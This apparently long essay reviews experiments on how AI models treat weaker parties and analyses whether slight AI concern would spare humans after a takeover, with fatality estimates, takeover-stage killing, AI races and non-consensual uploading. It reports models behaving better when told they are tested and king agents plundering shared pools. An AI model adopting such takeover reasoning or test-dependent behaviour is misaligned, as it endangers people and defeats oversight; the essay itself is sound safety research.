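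The models offered kind words more often than practical help. When a reviewer insulted a subagent, an AI working under Claude, Gemini or GPT, the managing model comforted it in 43% of trials. No model reported the reviewer in more than 10% of its trials.

The models also designed experiments that gave another AI an impossible task. Without being asked, Claude added a way for the subject to quit 29% of the time, GPT 18% and Gemini 2%. Claude sometimes wrote a message afterwards thanking the subject and explaining the experiment. But these protections were more common when the user described the work as research on AI welfare, so the models' behavior depended partly on what the user seemed to care about.

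### Which weaker parties get more care

Claude was more protective of larger models than of smaller ones. Cassel and colleagues asked it to design experiments on 66 models. The rank correlation between its concern for the models and their size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Size predicted Claude's concern better than the models' scores on a knowledge test did. When a user wanted to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue."

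*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that mental capacity also affected how models chose between humans and chimpanzees. The researchers asked seven models which of two dying patients should get the only dose of a medicine. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, none of the models had a preference, whereas people in an earlier study had favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater capacities, five models favoured the chimpanzee. The questions drew attention to mental capacity, which may have made the models give it more weight than they otherwise would.

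This principle could be dangerous for people to rely on, depending on how an AI applies it. If the AI's concern depends on a creature's absolute capacities, it has the same reason to care about people however clever it becomes. But if it compares others with itself, that reason weakens as it improves, and people could end up in the position of the very small model. Cassel and colleagues varied the size of the subject but not of the model running the experiment, so their result is consistent with both possibilities. Repeating the experiment with Claude models of several sizes running it would help to tell them apart.

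A model's training may affect the degree of mind it attributes to others. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that three small safety-trained models rated animals' minds 4.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.3 from people.

The tractor drivers favoured farm animals over wild ones. All nine killed wild animals more often, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all nine leaning the same way would be

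2 × (½)⁹ ≈ 0.004,

or about 4 in 1,000. Every model killed boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues think the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, though they may also have regarded some of the wild animals as pests. If property was the reason, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI systems will spare those who are of no use to anybody.

Farm animals did worse in another experiment, in which Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing and eating animals. The models went along with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. Perhaps models apply whichever human custom fits the situation, since farmers protect their livestock and many people who eat pigs would be horrified to eat a dog.

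### What models say and what they do

On a standard questionnaire about the moral standing of animals, answers from the models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested showed slightly more concern for animals than the average American's. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, where higher scores mean less concern, while people averaged about 3.6. But when the models had to choose between saving one human and saving up to a hundred dogs or pigs, they nearly always saved the human, and they favoured humans more strongly than adults or children did.

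The same researchers showed 17 models 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models identified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating against animals because of their species) but classified only 34% as morally wrong.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models booked outings for enthusiastic tourists when nobody mentioned animal welfare. In one scenario, set in Seville, the choices included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral rooftops. Averaged over the 13 scenarios, an agent choosing at random would book an outing that did not exploit animals 65% of the time.

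No model did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 booked harmless outings 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so only 19% of the time. The researchers then told the models that they worked for a travel company that wanted its trips to be good for people, animals and places. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude reached 94%.

The low scores do not prove that the models were indifferent to animals. The researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to what the tourist wanted, so a model could choose it just by being helpful. They also did not test human travel agents, who might well have booked the bullfight too. But the improvement shows that most of the models could easily have found a less harmful outing.

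The models avoided some kinds of cruelty much more than others. They booked harmless outings 83% of the time when the alternative was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. Models tended to do better when a larger share of the public discussion of an activity was about animal welfare (rank correlation 0.58), though 13 scenarios are too few to be confident. If models learn from human complaints which harms to avoid, they may overlook harms that people have not complained about.

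Caring about an obvious harm is different from noticing one that nobody mentions. Of the four models that took both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test. Claude Opus 4.8 killed only four animals in roughly 700 encounters when morality counted, yet its travel bookings were no kinder than random ones.

When models cause harm, they can usually recognize it. In Simhi and colleagues' business scenarios, models agreed with people about which options were harmful, but many still chose them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents sharing a fishery that could not feed them all expressed ethical concern even as they sacrificed one another and themselves. People who condemn factory farming but buy its products show a similar gap between judgment and action. Models' statements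 about the weak are therefore a poor guide to how much the models would give up for them.

### Does trained compassion last?

Developers could try to train models to be compassionate instead of relying on instructions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared two ways of doing this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy on about 2,500 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. They trained another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on thousands of ordinary examples unrelated to animals and tested how well the models reasoned about animal welfare.

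| Unrelated examples added | Score after training on documents | Score after training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on documents worked much better at first, but its advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. The scores do not show exactly how much compassion was left, because the other copy improved over the same period, perhaps just from practice at answering questions. The comparison also favoured the documents, which contained about 27 times as much text about compassion.

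Models trained on the animal documents, which never mentioned humans, gave more compassionate answers about humans than models trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after a later round of ordinary training. This is one of the more hopeful results, since it suggests that a model can learn a general concern for others from examples about one group. Teaching an AI to disregard animals could likewise make it less kind to people, though nobody tested that here.

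The effects of other training might last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* found that the effects of training on text about well-behaved AI systems persisted through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added their documents to a model that had already learned to act as an assistant. Both their training and the ordinary training that followed were tiny by commercial standards, so the figure of 5,000 examples is not a reliable estimate of how long compassion would last in a large model. They also tested only what the models wrote, not how they would act.

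### Tests, stand-ins and real power

Models may behave better because they know they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 19% to 10% when the researchers told it that its shift was an evaluation, and to 0.6% when they told it that animals counted towards the score. Telling Haiku 4.5 about the evaluation barely changed its behavior, but it also stopped killing almost entirely once animals counted. The travel researchers searched 3,120 transcripts for signs that a model suspected a test and found none, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

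Calling a situation a game can change a model's behavior as well. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent to take its energy in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions described the situation as a game. The two Claude models did not attack in either version. The number of trials seems to have been very small, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that slight changes in wording can also alter how much a model gives when it divides money with someone who has no say.

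Animals are also imperfect stand-ins for people, because models that would save one human rather than a hundred dogs would probably swerve more readily for a child than for a pig. AI agents are imperfect stand-ins too, since Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than other models, and people do not belong to a model family.

None of these models held real power over anyone, which is the largest limitation. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose a test of how a powerful AI treats weaker agents, based on how humans treat animals, but they have not run it. An AI passes if it scores high on using others, controlling them and preserving itself, while showing limited care. This pass mark is strange because a factory farmer who cares for a pet dog might meet it.

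*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) varied how much power a model had, but only over copies of itself. Four agents drew money from a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to a limit of $120, so together they could take $60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it. In one version, all four had equal power. In another, a "boss" chose last but could take no more than anyone else. In others, a "king" chose last and could take everything that was left, and sometimes the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

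Across the six models with detailed results, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in an average of 90% of runs among equals, 47% under a boss, 23% under a king and 13% under a king who could lie. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run as a boss and in none as a king. GPT-4o kept it going in every run in both roles, except when the king could lie. Each figure for a single model comes from only five runs.

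Some of this was bad planning rather than callousness. With GPT-4o mini as king, the pool collapsed in the first round and the whole group earned about 42 points. When the agents were equals, each had earned about 258, so the king would have done far better by taking less.

In runs where the pool survived, GPT-4o and o3, playing as kings, took little in the early rounds and then a large share in the last one, when there was no future harvest left to protect. Under the scoring rules, each $3 that a king took in that round raised its own score by a quarter of a point and lowered the other three agents' combined score by 2.25 points. Thompson's uncaring AI would switch from taxing to plundering in the same way.

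Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with people as the subjects. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how far models help users who want to shift power, including at other people's expense, but not what models do with power of their own.

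## How strong would an AI's concern have to be, and what would it preserve?

A patient AI with no rivals could probably keep the Earth livable using less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control, so even a faint concern for people might save them. If it were racing other AI systems, or if people could still stop it, it might have to give up millions of times more to do so. The strength of its concern would also not determine what it preserved, because it could keep people alive in a form, or under conditions, that they would hate.

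### What sparing the Earth would cost

By the time sunlight reaches the Earth, at a distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². A planet of radius *R* catches only what falls on its disc, which is a share of

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (6,370 km)² ÷ (4 × (150 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares this share, 4.5 parts in ten billion, to $77 out of $170 billion.

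The by-products of industry are probably a greater danger than darkness. Christiano thinks that those of very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate well before anyone enclosed the Sun. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet has to get hotter to radiate it away. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that this heat alone would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point after 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, as AI's power demand has recently. At 1% a year it would take about 1,000 years, which fits the limit that Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, found for planets like the Earth.

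AI-run industry might grow much faster than that. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, an economy that doubled its energy use every year would warm the planet by 10°C in about ten years, enough to make large regions too hot to live in. It would bring the planet to boiling point in a little over 14 years, when its energy use would be about 22,000 times today's.

An AI could avoid this by moving its heaviest industry into space, and the main drawback would be delay. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would slow the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that AI systems would give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control.

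Astronomy supports the second figure, if the first is right. Because space is expanding, distant galaxies keep slipping out of reach for good. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the part of the universe anyone could still reach from here shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. A month's delay would therefore cost about

(1 ÷ 12) × (1 ÷ 5 billion) = 1 part in 60 billion.

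The month is a guess, but it would not have to be accurate. A delay of ten years would still cost only two billionths.

### Why the same number supports opposite conclusions

Yudkowsky and Greenblatt agree that sparing people would take a tiny share of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky argues that this does not help people if the AI has no wish to spare them. Greenblatt starts from an AI that does care slightly, and the fewer resources sparing people takes, the less the AI has to care. Both arguments can be right. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to care and how that care would work.

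Some readers objected that Bernard Arnault does give money away. One put his charitable giving at around $100 million, or 0.06% of his $170 billion, a fraction more than a million times as large as the Earth's share of sunlight. This weakens the example somewhat, but Arnault chose the causes. As Yudkowsky points out, even someone who spent $77 each on things at random would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible things to spend it on. Another reader replied that people would only be asking to keep something they already have, and that a rich man might well grant such a request. An AI might too if it had some respect for what belongs to others, but without that respect it would treat the sunlight reaching Earth as energy it had lost.

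Astronomical wealth creates a harder problem. Ord notes that losing one part in 5 billion a year still means losing three galaxies. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, a month's delay loses 25 billion of them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that cares slightly about people need not spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

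Whether people survive can depend on the form an AI's concern takes, as two hypothetical AIs illustrate. The first reserves a billionth of its resources for people. Delaying its plans by a month to spare them uses a sixtieth of that reserve, so they survive. The second has no reserve and takes whichever option it prefers. It values humanity's survival as much as a billion stars, but it would lose 25 billion stars by waiting a month, so people die.

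Greenblatt replied that only the first AI has the kind of care he means, and that this kind is fairly natural. He thinks even rather utilitarian people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this was true of humans but a poor description of AI systems trained by trial and reward. Researchers could test current models for this kind of care by giving them ten times the resources and seeing whether they spend ten times as much on the weak. The results would not settle how a superintelligence would behave, but they would be better evidence than an example about fruit.

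### How many people would die?

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that an AI takeover has happened and then adds up the ways it could kill people:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. That gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or roughly 70%, for a motive that exists and suffices.
2. There is also some chance of a much stronger motive (30%), or of AI systems that do not want to expand quickly. After allowing for these, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25%. This includes a 15% chance of extinction.
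3. AI systems might actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. This adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.
4. If industry does not cause extinction, the takeover itself kills a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The chance of extinction comes to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected share of deaths is

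25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the second digit of the estimates isn't reliable. The steps still show that the 85% is the guess that matters most.

Most of that 85% comes from possible deals with others rather than from care. Greenblatt later put the chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%. He thought it about 75% likely that somebody else would offer them a good enough deal, provided they were open to one. The other party might be aliens whom the AI met later, or civilizations it could never contact but whose behaviour it could predict, an idea known as acausal trade. Similarly, a landowner may spare a wood because a charity pays for it, without caring about the trees. If care were the only motive, the first step would give 0.35 × 0.8 = 28% instead of 68%. The comparison with conservation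 supports only the part of the estimate that rests on care.

One reader gave these motives a combined probability of at most 10–15%, partly because aliens kind enough to pay might be just as happy with a trillion contented beings somewhere else. After further argument, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%.

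John Clark Levin, writing on LessWrong in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He thinks few outcomes lie between almost no deaths and almost total extermination. If people saw the oceans heating up, they would fight, and either win or give the AI a reason to destroy them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. An AI would kill billions incidentally and let the rest live only if its concern for people were strong enough to make it seize power without a massacre, but too weak to make it care about the deaths it caused afterward.

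Levin also compares takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board. The comparison is not very convincing, because passengers all suffer the same impact, whereas people are spread over a planet. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europeans, and the rest survived. Levin's point about irrationality is better. Current AI systems that defy people often seem to have slipped into a deluded or malicious character, and an AI in that state would not weigh what it would lose by sparing people against anything.

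Levin groups the survival of a few people in zoo-like conditions with extinction, while Greenblatt does not. This difference hardly affects the number of deaths, but it matters a good deal to anyone who mainly wants humanity to continue.

### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt's 20% covers three ways in which an AI could care slightly about people and still let its industry kill them. The first is impatience. Suppose an AI values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay then costs it

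1 − 0.99^(1/12) ≈ 0.0008,

or about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the cost to a perfectly patient AI. Impatience has an advantage for people, though. An AI that cared little about the distant future would have less to gain from a takeover, and would be more willing to accept a deal.

A race could be much worse. Suppose two equal AI systems have industries that double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of its rival, with a third of the total instead of half. They could avoid this by both pausing for a month, but each would have to be able to check that the other had stopped.

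Some wishes are also too small for anyone to act on. A billionth of a $50,000 income is a two-hundredth of a cent, and the time a household would spend reading an appeal for it is worth more than that. Greenblatt says people and organizations almost never handle priorities this small well unless they fit in with something else they are doing. He thinks an AI running an enormous industrial expansion might do better, so he considers it plausible but unlikely that such an AI would care slightly and never act on it.

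Killing during the takeover is a separate danger, because the AI would not yet have most of the resources that would make sparing people a small sacrifice. If killing people raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up, on average, a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain. Weaker AI systems would have more reason to kill, because they would find it harder to win otherwise. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and if there were more rogue systems, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from, say, releasing a plague.

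Greenblatt takes some comfort from human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless. Several commenters replied that coup leaders want a country to rule and foreigners to trade with, while an AI might want neither. This is a serious objection, but an AI could also build up power gradually. A massacre would then add little to its chances of taking control and might provoke people into resisting while they still could.

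The table compares what an AI would give up by sparing people in these situations. In every row but the third, sparing people is assumed to take a month.

| The AI's situation | What it would give up |
|---|---|
| Patient, with no rivals | 1 part in 60 billion |
| Values things 1% less for each year of waiting | 1 part in 1,200 |
| Could raise its chance of winning by one percentage point by killing people | 1 part in 100 |
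| Racing an equal rival, with industry that doubles every month | 1 part in 3 |

People spend at most about 0.2% of world output on nature, much of it for practical reasons. An equally generous AI would spare people in the first two situations but not in the last two. If it were willing to spend only one or two millionths of output, the share people spend on particular endangered species, it would spare people only in the first situation.

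### Caring about people in the wrong way

A stronger concern would not help if it had the wrong object. Soares objects that an AI could be kind in Christiano's sense, which Soares calls "pseudokind", in many ways, and that few of them would give people a life they could accept. For instance, a baby wants things now, and an AI trying to give the baby what it wants would have to decide whether to let it grow up. The baby's wishes do not settle that question, though people have strong views about it.

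Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples, which they do not offer as predictions, on a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might grant any wish within a small budget of energy and matter until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might let people change but steer those changes towards its own strange tastes. Or it might decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

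*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* also argues that any wish an AI had to preserve people would mix with its other wishes, as people's wish to preserve nature mixes with theirs. It gives the gastric-brooding frog and the giant earwig as examples of animals that died out with little public notice. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about half a million children a year. Others might keep botflies and screwworms but alter them, so that the larvae numbed their hosts before eating them or the flies laid their eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind just as horrible and alter people to remove them.

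This argument holds even if the AI cares a lot about preserving humanity. Pug breeders, for example, wanted pugs to exist and still gave them flat faces. Suppose an AI would give up a tenth of its resources to keep humanity in existence, but slightly prefers a humanity that never feels lonely. If preserving the edited version takes no more resources, the AI will make the edit. A stronger wish to preserve humanity would change nothing, since both versions satisfy it.

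Christiano answers that kindness, in his sense, aims at what the weaker party wants, so a kind helper would stop if the weaker party hated the help. He thinks people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, not only about having cow-shaped things in the landscape. An AI with that attitude would not remove loneliness from people who objected. It also would not have to work out what they would want after ideal reflection, since ordinary respect for their right to run their own lives would be enough to avoid anything as bad as killing them.

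Soares worries less about people who object openly than about people who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to one permanently if they had the power. Another participant replied that a helper who was afraid of causing such an outcome could withhold the power and leave the weaker party alone.

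Leaving others alone is harder when they want something terrible. One commenter imagined a planet whose inhabitants believe the best future is one in which a machine turns them all, including their children, into paperclips. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand armed intervention, whatever the inhabitants said. That seems right, and it shows a limit to human respect for what others want. But the case is extreme, and rescuing the children is different from what Soares fears most, which is changing a harmless people to suit one's own taste.

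### Earth, shelters and uploads

The cheapest way to keep people alive is unlikely to be the one they would choose. Greenblatt ranks three outcomes by cost:

- A livable Earth is the most expensive, though it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.
- Keeping people in shelters while industry boils the oceans outside would cost less.
- Keeping them only as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, might cost about a trillionth, and possibly less.

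Shelters need few resources because human bodies use little energy. At about 100 watts each, 8 billion people run on 800 gigawatts, which is less than five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take much more, since crops turn only a small part of sunlight into edible energy, but people would still need far less than a whole planet.

Keeping people as uploads would take even fewer resources, because the AI could use the matter needed to sustain a living person for something else. One commenter allowed each person eight tonnes of material for a minimally comfortable life, and estimated that a computer of that mass, built to the limits of physics, could do as much in one second as all of today's computers could in about 3 billion years. An AI that wanted computation above all would therefore give up a great deal of it by keeping a person alive. It could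 also store uploads indefinitely, or sell copies to any aliens who were curious about humans.

Philosophers dispute whether an uploaded person has survived, and the estimates of deaths depend on the answer. Greenblatt does not count uploading as death if the person consents, or would be content with it on reflection. Soares thinks most people would say they had died if an AI destroyed their bodies and stored a record of their brains. Another commenter suspected that an AI might upload people without asking, on the grounds that it knew what they would think after a month of getting used to the idea. Greenblatt thought this outcome would be odd, since keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources, and an AI that made any effort to preserve people would probably be doing it because of what people wanted.

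Leaving people alone, as the reply to Soares suggests, takes the most resources of the three outcomes, because people can't run their own lives if someone else has made the planet too hot to live on. The AI would probably still prevent them from building a rival to it. Christiano accepts that an AI willing to devote only a trillionth of its resources to people might keep nothing but their stored minds, but he doesn't think anyone would have to die if it were willing to devote a billionth.

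## Could such concern replace human bargaining power?

Concern for people could only partly replace their bargaining power. It could keep them alive after they had lost that power, but they would have no firm say in how they lived and no remedy if the AI systems changed their minds. If many AI systems each had the power to ruin the planet, concern would protect people only if almost all of the systems cared, or if those that cared restrained the rest.

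### Gentle usage without justice

David Hume imagined such a relationship in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In his example, humans live among creatures that can reason but are too weak in body and mind to resist mistreatment or make anyone suffer for it. Hume thought people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, meaning a disinterested concern for others' happiness. But people would not owe them justice, and the creatures could have no rights or property; Hume wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

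Hume's reason was that rules of justice exist because they are useful. Neighbours leave each other's cattle alone because each gains from the arrangement. Creatures that cannot take anything back have no restraint to offer in exchange, so the stronger party gains nothing by accepting rules. Hume thought people were plainly in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to abandon humanity as well as justice. Gentle usage therefore also failed in one of his own examples.

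Humans would fit Hume's description of the weak if they met a species with much more advanced technology, a point that *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac 2015) attributes to the philosopher Brian Barry. Their intelligence would not protect them, since the weak creatures in Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980) also understand enough to obey, hand over their possessions and resent their position. These creatures lack only a way to make their resentment felt, and could press for better rules if they found one.

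Many philosophers reject the idea that justice extends only to those who can benefit others in return. Martha Nussbaum (2003) finds traces of this idea in the best modern theories. David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from bargains among self-interested people, accepted that his approach left out people with severe disabilities, who might need more from the others than they contributed. John Rawls's theory was more generous, since people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own race, class or sex. But he still assumed that those choosing were roughly equal in power and able to cooperate throughout their lives.

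Nussbaum describes Sesha Kittay, who loves music and hugs her parents but will never walk, talk or read. If a theory starts from a bargain for mutual advantage, the bargainers design society before anyone considers Sesha. Nussbaum agrees that disabled people contribute a great deal when others let them, but she doesn't think this fixes the theory, since a claim to care should not depend on what a person can give in return. Nearly everyone is helpless in infancy, and many people become helpless again in old age.

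Nussbaum is right about what people owe to those who cannot bargain. But an AI could owe humans justice in the same way and still not give it to them. Hume was also describing what the strong tend to do, and broiler sheds are evidence for his description.

### The kind master

Suppose an AI treated people gently for as long as it existed. Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, argues that they would still be unfree. In an interview with Persuasion, he recalls a Roman example of a slave whose master is gentle and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does more or less as he likes, but only because the master allows it.

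According to Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) compares a dominated person to someone who finds every door open but has to pass a doorkeeper who could shut any of them.

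A slave who learns to read the master's moods will be whipped less often but will be no freer. Likewise, people might become very good at pleasing an AI and gain only better treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the republican remedy is to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. Much alignment research instead aims to give AI systems better values, while research on oversight and shutdown is closer to the republican remedy.

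Critics reply that people want freedom for security against interference, which a reliably kind master would provide. Few people think it wrong that parents have great power over small children, but children grow up, and the law limits what parents can do to them until then.

Power over someone need not be domination if that person controls how it is used. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, even if she begs for it sooner. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he does so on her instructions. An AI far more capable than any human could be in Bob's position, as long as people could still instruct and replace it.

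Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive may not care whether Pettit's account of freedom is right. Bargaining power also has practical uses that do not depend on that account.

### What bargaining power does

Bargaining power does four things for those who have it:

- It protects them whatever the other side values.
- It gives them a say in the terms.
- It makes the other side correct its mistakes.
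- It goes on working if the other side's values change.

Kindness can't protect people from an AI that isn't kind. In an essay on being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips), Carlsmith observes that only hard power and ethics make anyone respect a boundary in Yudkowsky's picture of the future. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to have all the hard power and no ethics. Bargaining power is also limited, because it protects only those who have some. A strike by chip workers would help Sesha Kittay only if the strikers cared about her.

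A kind AI might give people some say in how it treats them. Carlsmith thinks niceness includes giving weight to what others want, and letting them run their own affairs even when they run them badly. He imagines a law-abiding sect of humans who spend all their money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but they should not seize the paperclips. People could live comfortably beside an AI that likewise let them pursue things it considered wasteful.

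However, Carlsmith allows exceptions to prevent serious harm, and the stronger party would decide when one applied. Yudkowsky once asked an interviewer to imagine waking up inside a computer run by very slow aliens who practised something like factory farming, and whether he would take over their world to stop it. An AI that cared about chickens could ask the same question about humans. It might well be right to intervene, but people would have no say in how far the intervention went.

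Zagorac discusses a similar case from the philosopher Michael Ridge. A spaceship's crew finds a planet near ecological collapse. Its inhabitants know this and would live just as well elsewhere, but they refuse to leave, so the crew moves them by force. Humanity in Hume's sense permits this, because it requires the strong to act for others' good as the strong understand it. Zagorac adds that humanity applies only where the strong have no competing interest, and that it does not change the inequality of power.

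If Ridge's crew were wrong about the new planet, kindness alone would not reveal the mistake. Pug owners loved their dogs and still came to regard laboured breathing as normal. Unlike pugs, people can explain what is wrong, so a kind AI would probably make fewer such mistakes with them. But it could still decide that the people complaining did not know their own interests. Workers who can strike do not have to convince their employer that a complaint is reasonable, because a strike would cost the employer money.

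Kindness can also end when the powerful change their minds. The American government stopped protecting the habitat of endangered species after half a century, and Habryka expects an AI to lose its kindness when it thinks hard enough. Bargaining power can survive such a change in values, but it is lost when needs change, as when tractors replaced horses without anyone having to like horses less. If people's usefulness and their ability to do damage both shrink as AI improves, as Mohseni assumes, then bargaining power will run out first, and an AI with stable values might be safer to depend on.

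### Advocates with power of their own

Humans who act for animals give them a partial substitute for bargaining power. When campaigners pressed McDonald's over caged hens, the company had something to fear from its customers, though not from the hens. Kindness alone cannot protect animals from people who do not care about them, but advocates can, by using their own votes, money and time in court on the animals' behalf.

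The best human example of concern replacing bargaining power may be the schooling of disabled children in America. In 1892 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a school system's decision to exclude a boy with a mental disability because his behaviour disturbed the others. Eighty years later, a federal court ruled that Washington's schools could not turn such children away, even if they were short of money. In 1975 Congress gave disabled children nationwide a right to a free, suitable education, which their parents could enforce in court. Some of these children would never repay what their schooling cost, yet they received something much closer to justice than to kind treatment.

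Advocates are less good at giving the weak a say. Francione and Charlton advocate for dogs and would let them die out, which would appall other advocates for dogs, and the dogs cannot choose between them. But disabled people have taken over much of the movement for their rights, and humans could presumably instruct an AI advocate far better than dogs can instruct a human one.

The advocates also need power that the other side respects. Parents of disabled children could vote, and they argued before judges whose orders school boards obeyed. If AI systems held effectively all power, humans would need advocates among the AI systems and could not dismiss those advocates for serving them badly.

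### One friend among a hundred

How many AI systems would have to care depends on what the others can do. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that 100 AI systems have equal resources, and that only one of them cares about people, enough to spend 1% of what it has on them. Its budget is

1% × 1% = 1 part in 10,000

of all resources. Greenblatt thinks a livable Earth would take well under a billionth, so this one system could pay for it 100,000 times over. It could simply buy the Earth from the rest, provided that they respected its property and kept their agreements.

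Suppose any one of the 100 could make the Earth unlivable, for example by releasing a plague or building so much industry that its heat cooked the surface. Money from one friend would no longer be enough, because all the others would have to accept the deal. If each independently has a probability *q* of sparing people, the probability that they all do is *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each system spares people | Chance that all 100 do |
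|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Economists call something like this a weakest-link problem. A dyke holds back the sea only as well as its lowest section does.

The table understates the chance that all the systems would spare people if the systems resemble one another. A hundred copies of the same model would probably all spare people or all fail to, so if one copy had a 99% chance of sparing people, the chance that all hundred would do so would be close to 99%. But a single flaw in training could also turn all hundred against people at once.

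The caring systems could also restrain the others, as rangers keep poachers out of a park. One caring system might be enough if defence were much easier than attack, but even 99 might fail if a single plague could kill everyone.

Paying to keep people safe could also endanger them, because a system that knows another will pay has a reason to threaten them. Militia-backed charcoal producers in Congo killed gorillas because a park's defenders cared about gorillas. People could become hostages in the same way if one rich AI system cared about them and many others were indifferent. The system that cared might do better to refuse all such demands and punish whoever made them, but that again requires power as well as money.

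### Would competition remove the concern?

Even if most AI systems cared about humans at first, their successors might not. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay on LessWrong, assumes that AI systems are fairly nice, that good defences stop the first attempts to seize power, and that everyone agrees to leave the Earth as a protected zone. It still predicts that most humans would probably die within 10 to 80 years, or survive only by giving up much of what makes them human.

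According to the selection argument, there will be many slightly different lineages of digital minds, because people and the minds themselves can copy and modify them. At least one lineage will probably be "grabby", meaning that it takes resources as fast as it can. Its descendants inherit the trait and come to own more than everyone else. While the solar system still has unclaimed material, the other lineages can be generous and still get by, but eventually the grabby lineages will want what the generous ones have left alone.

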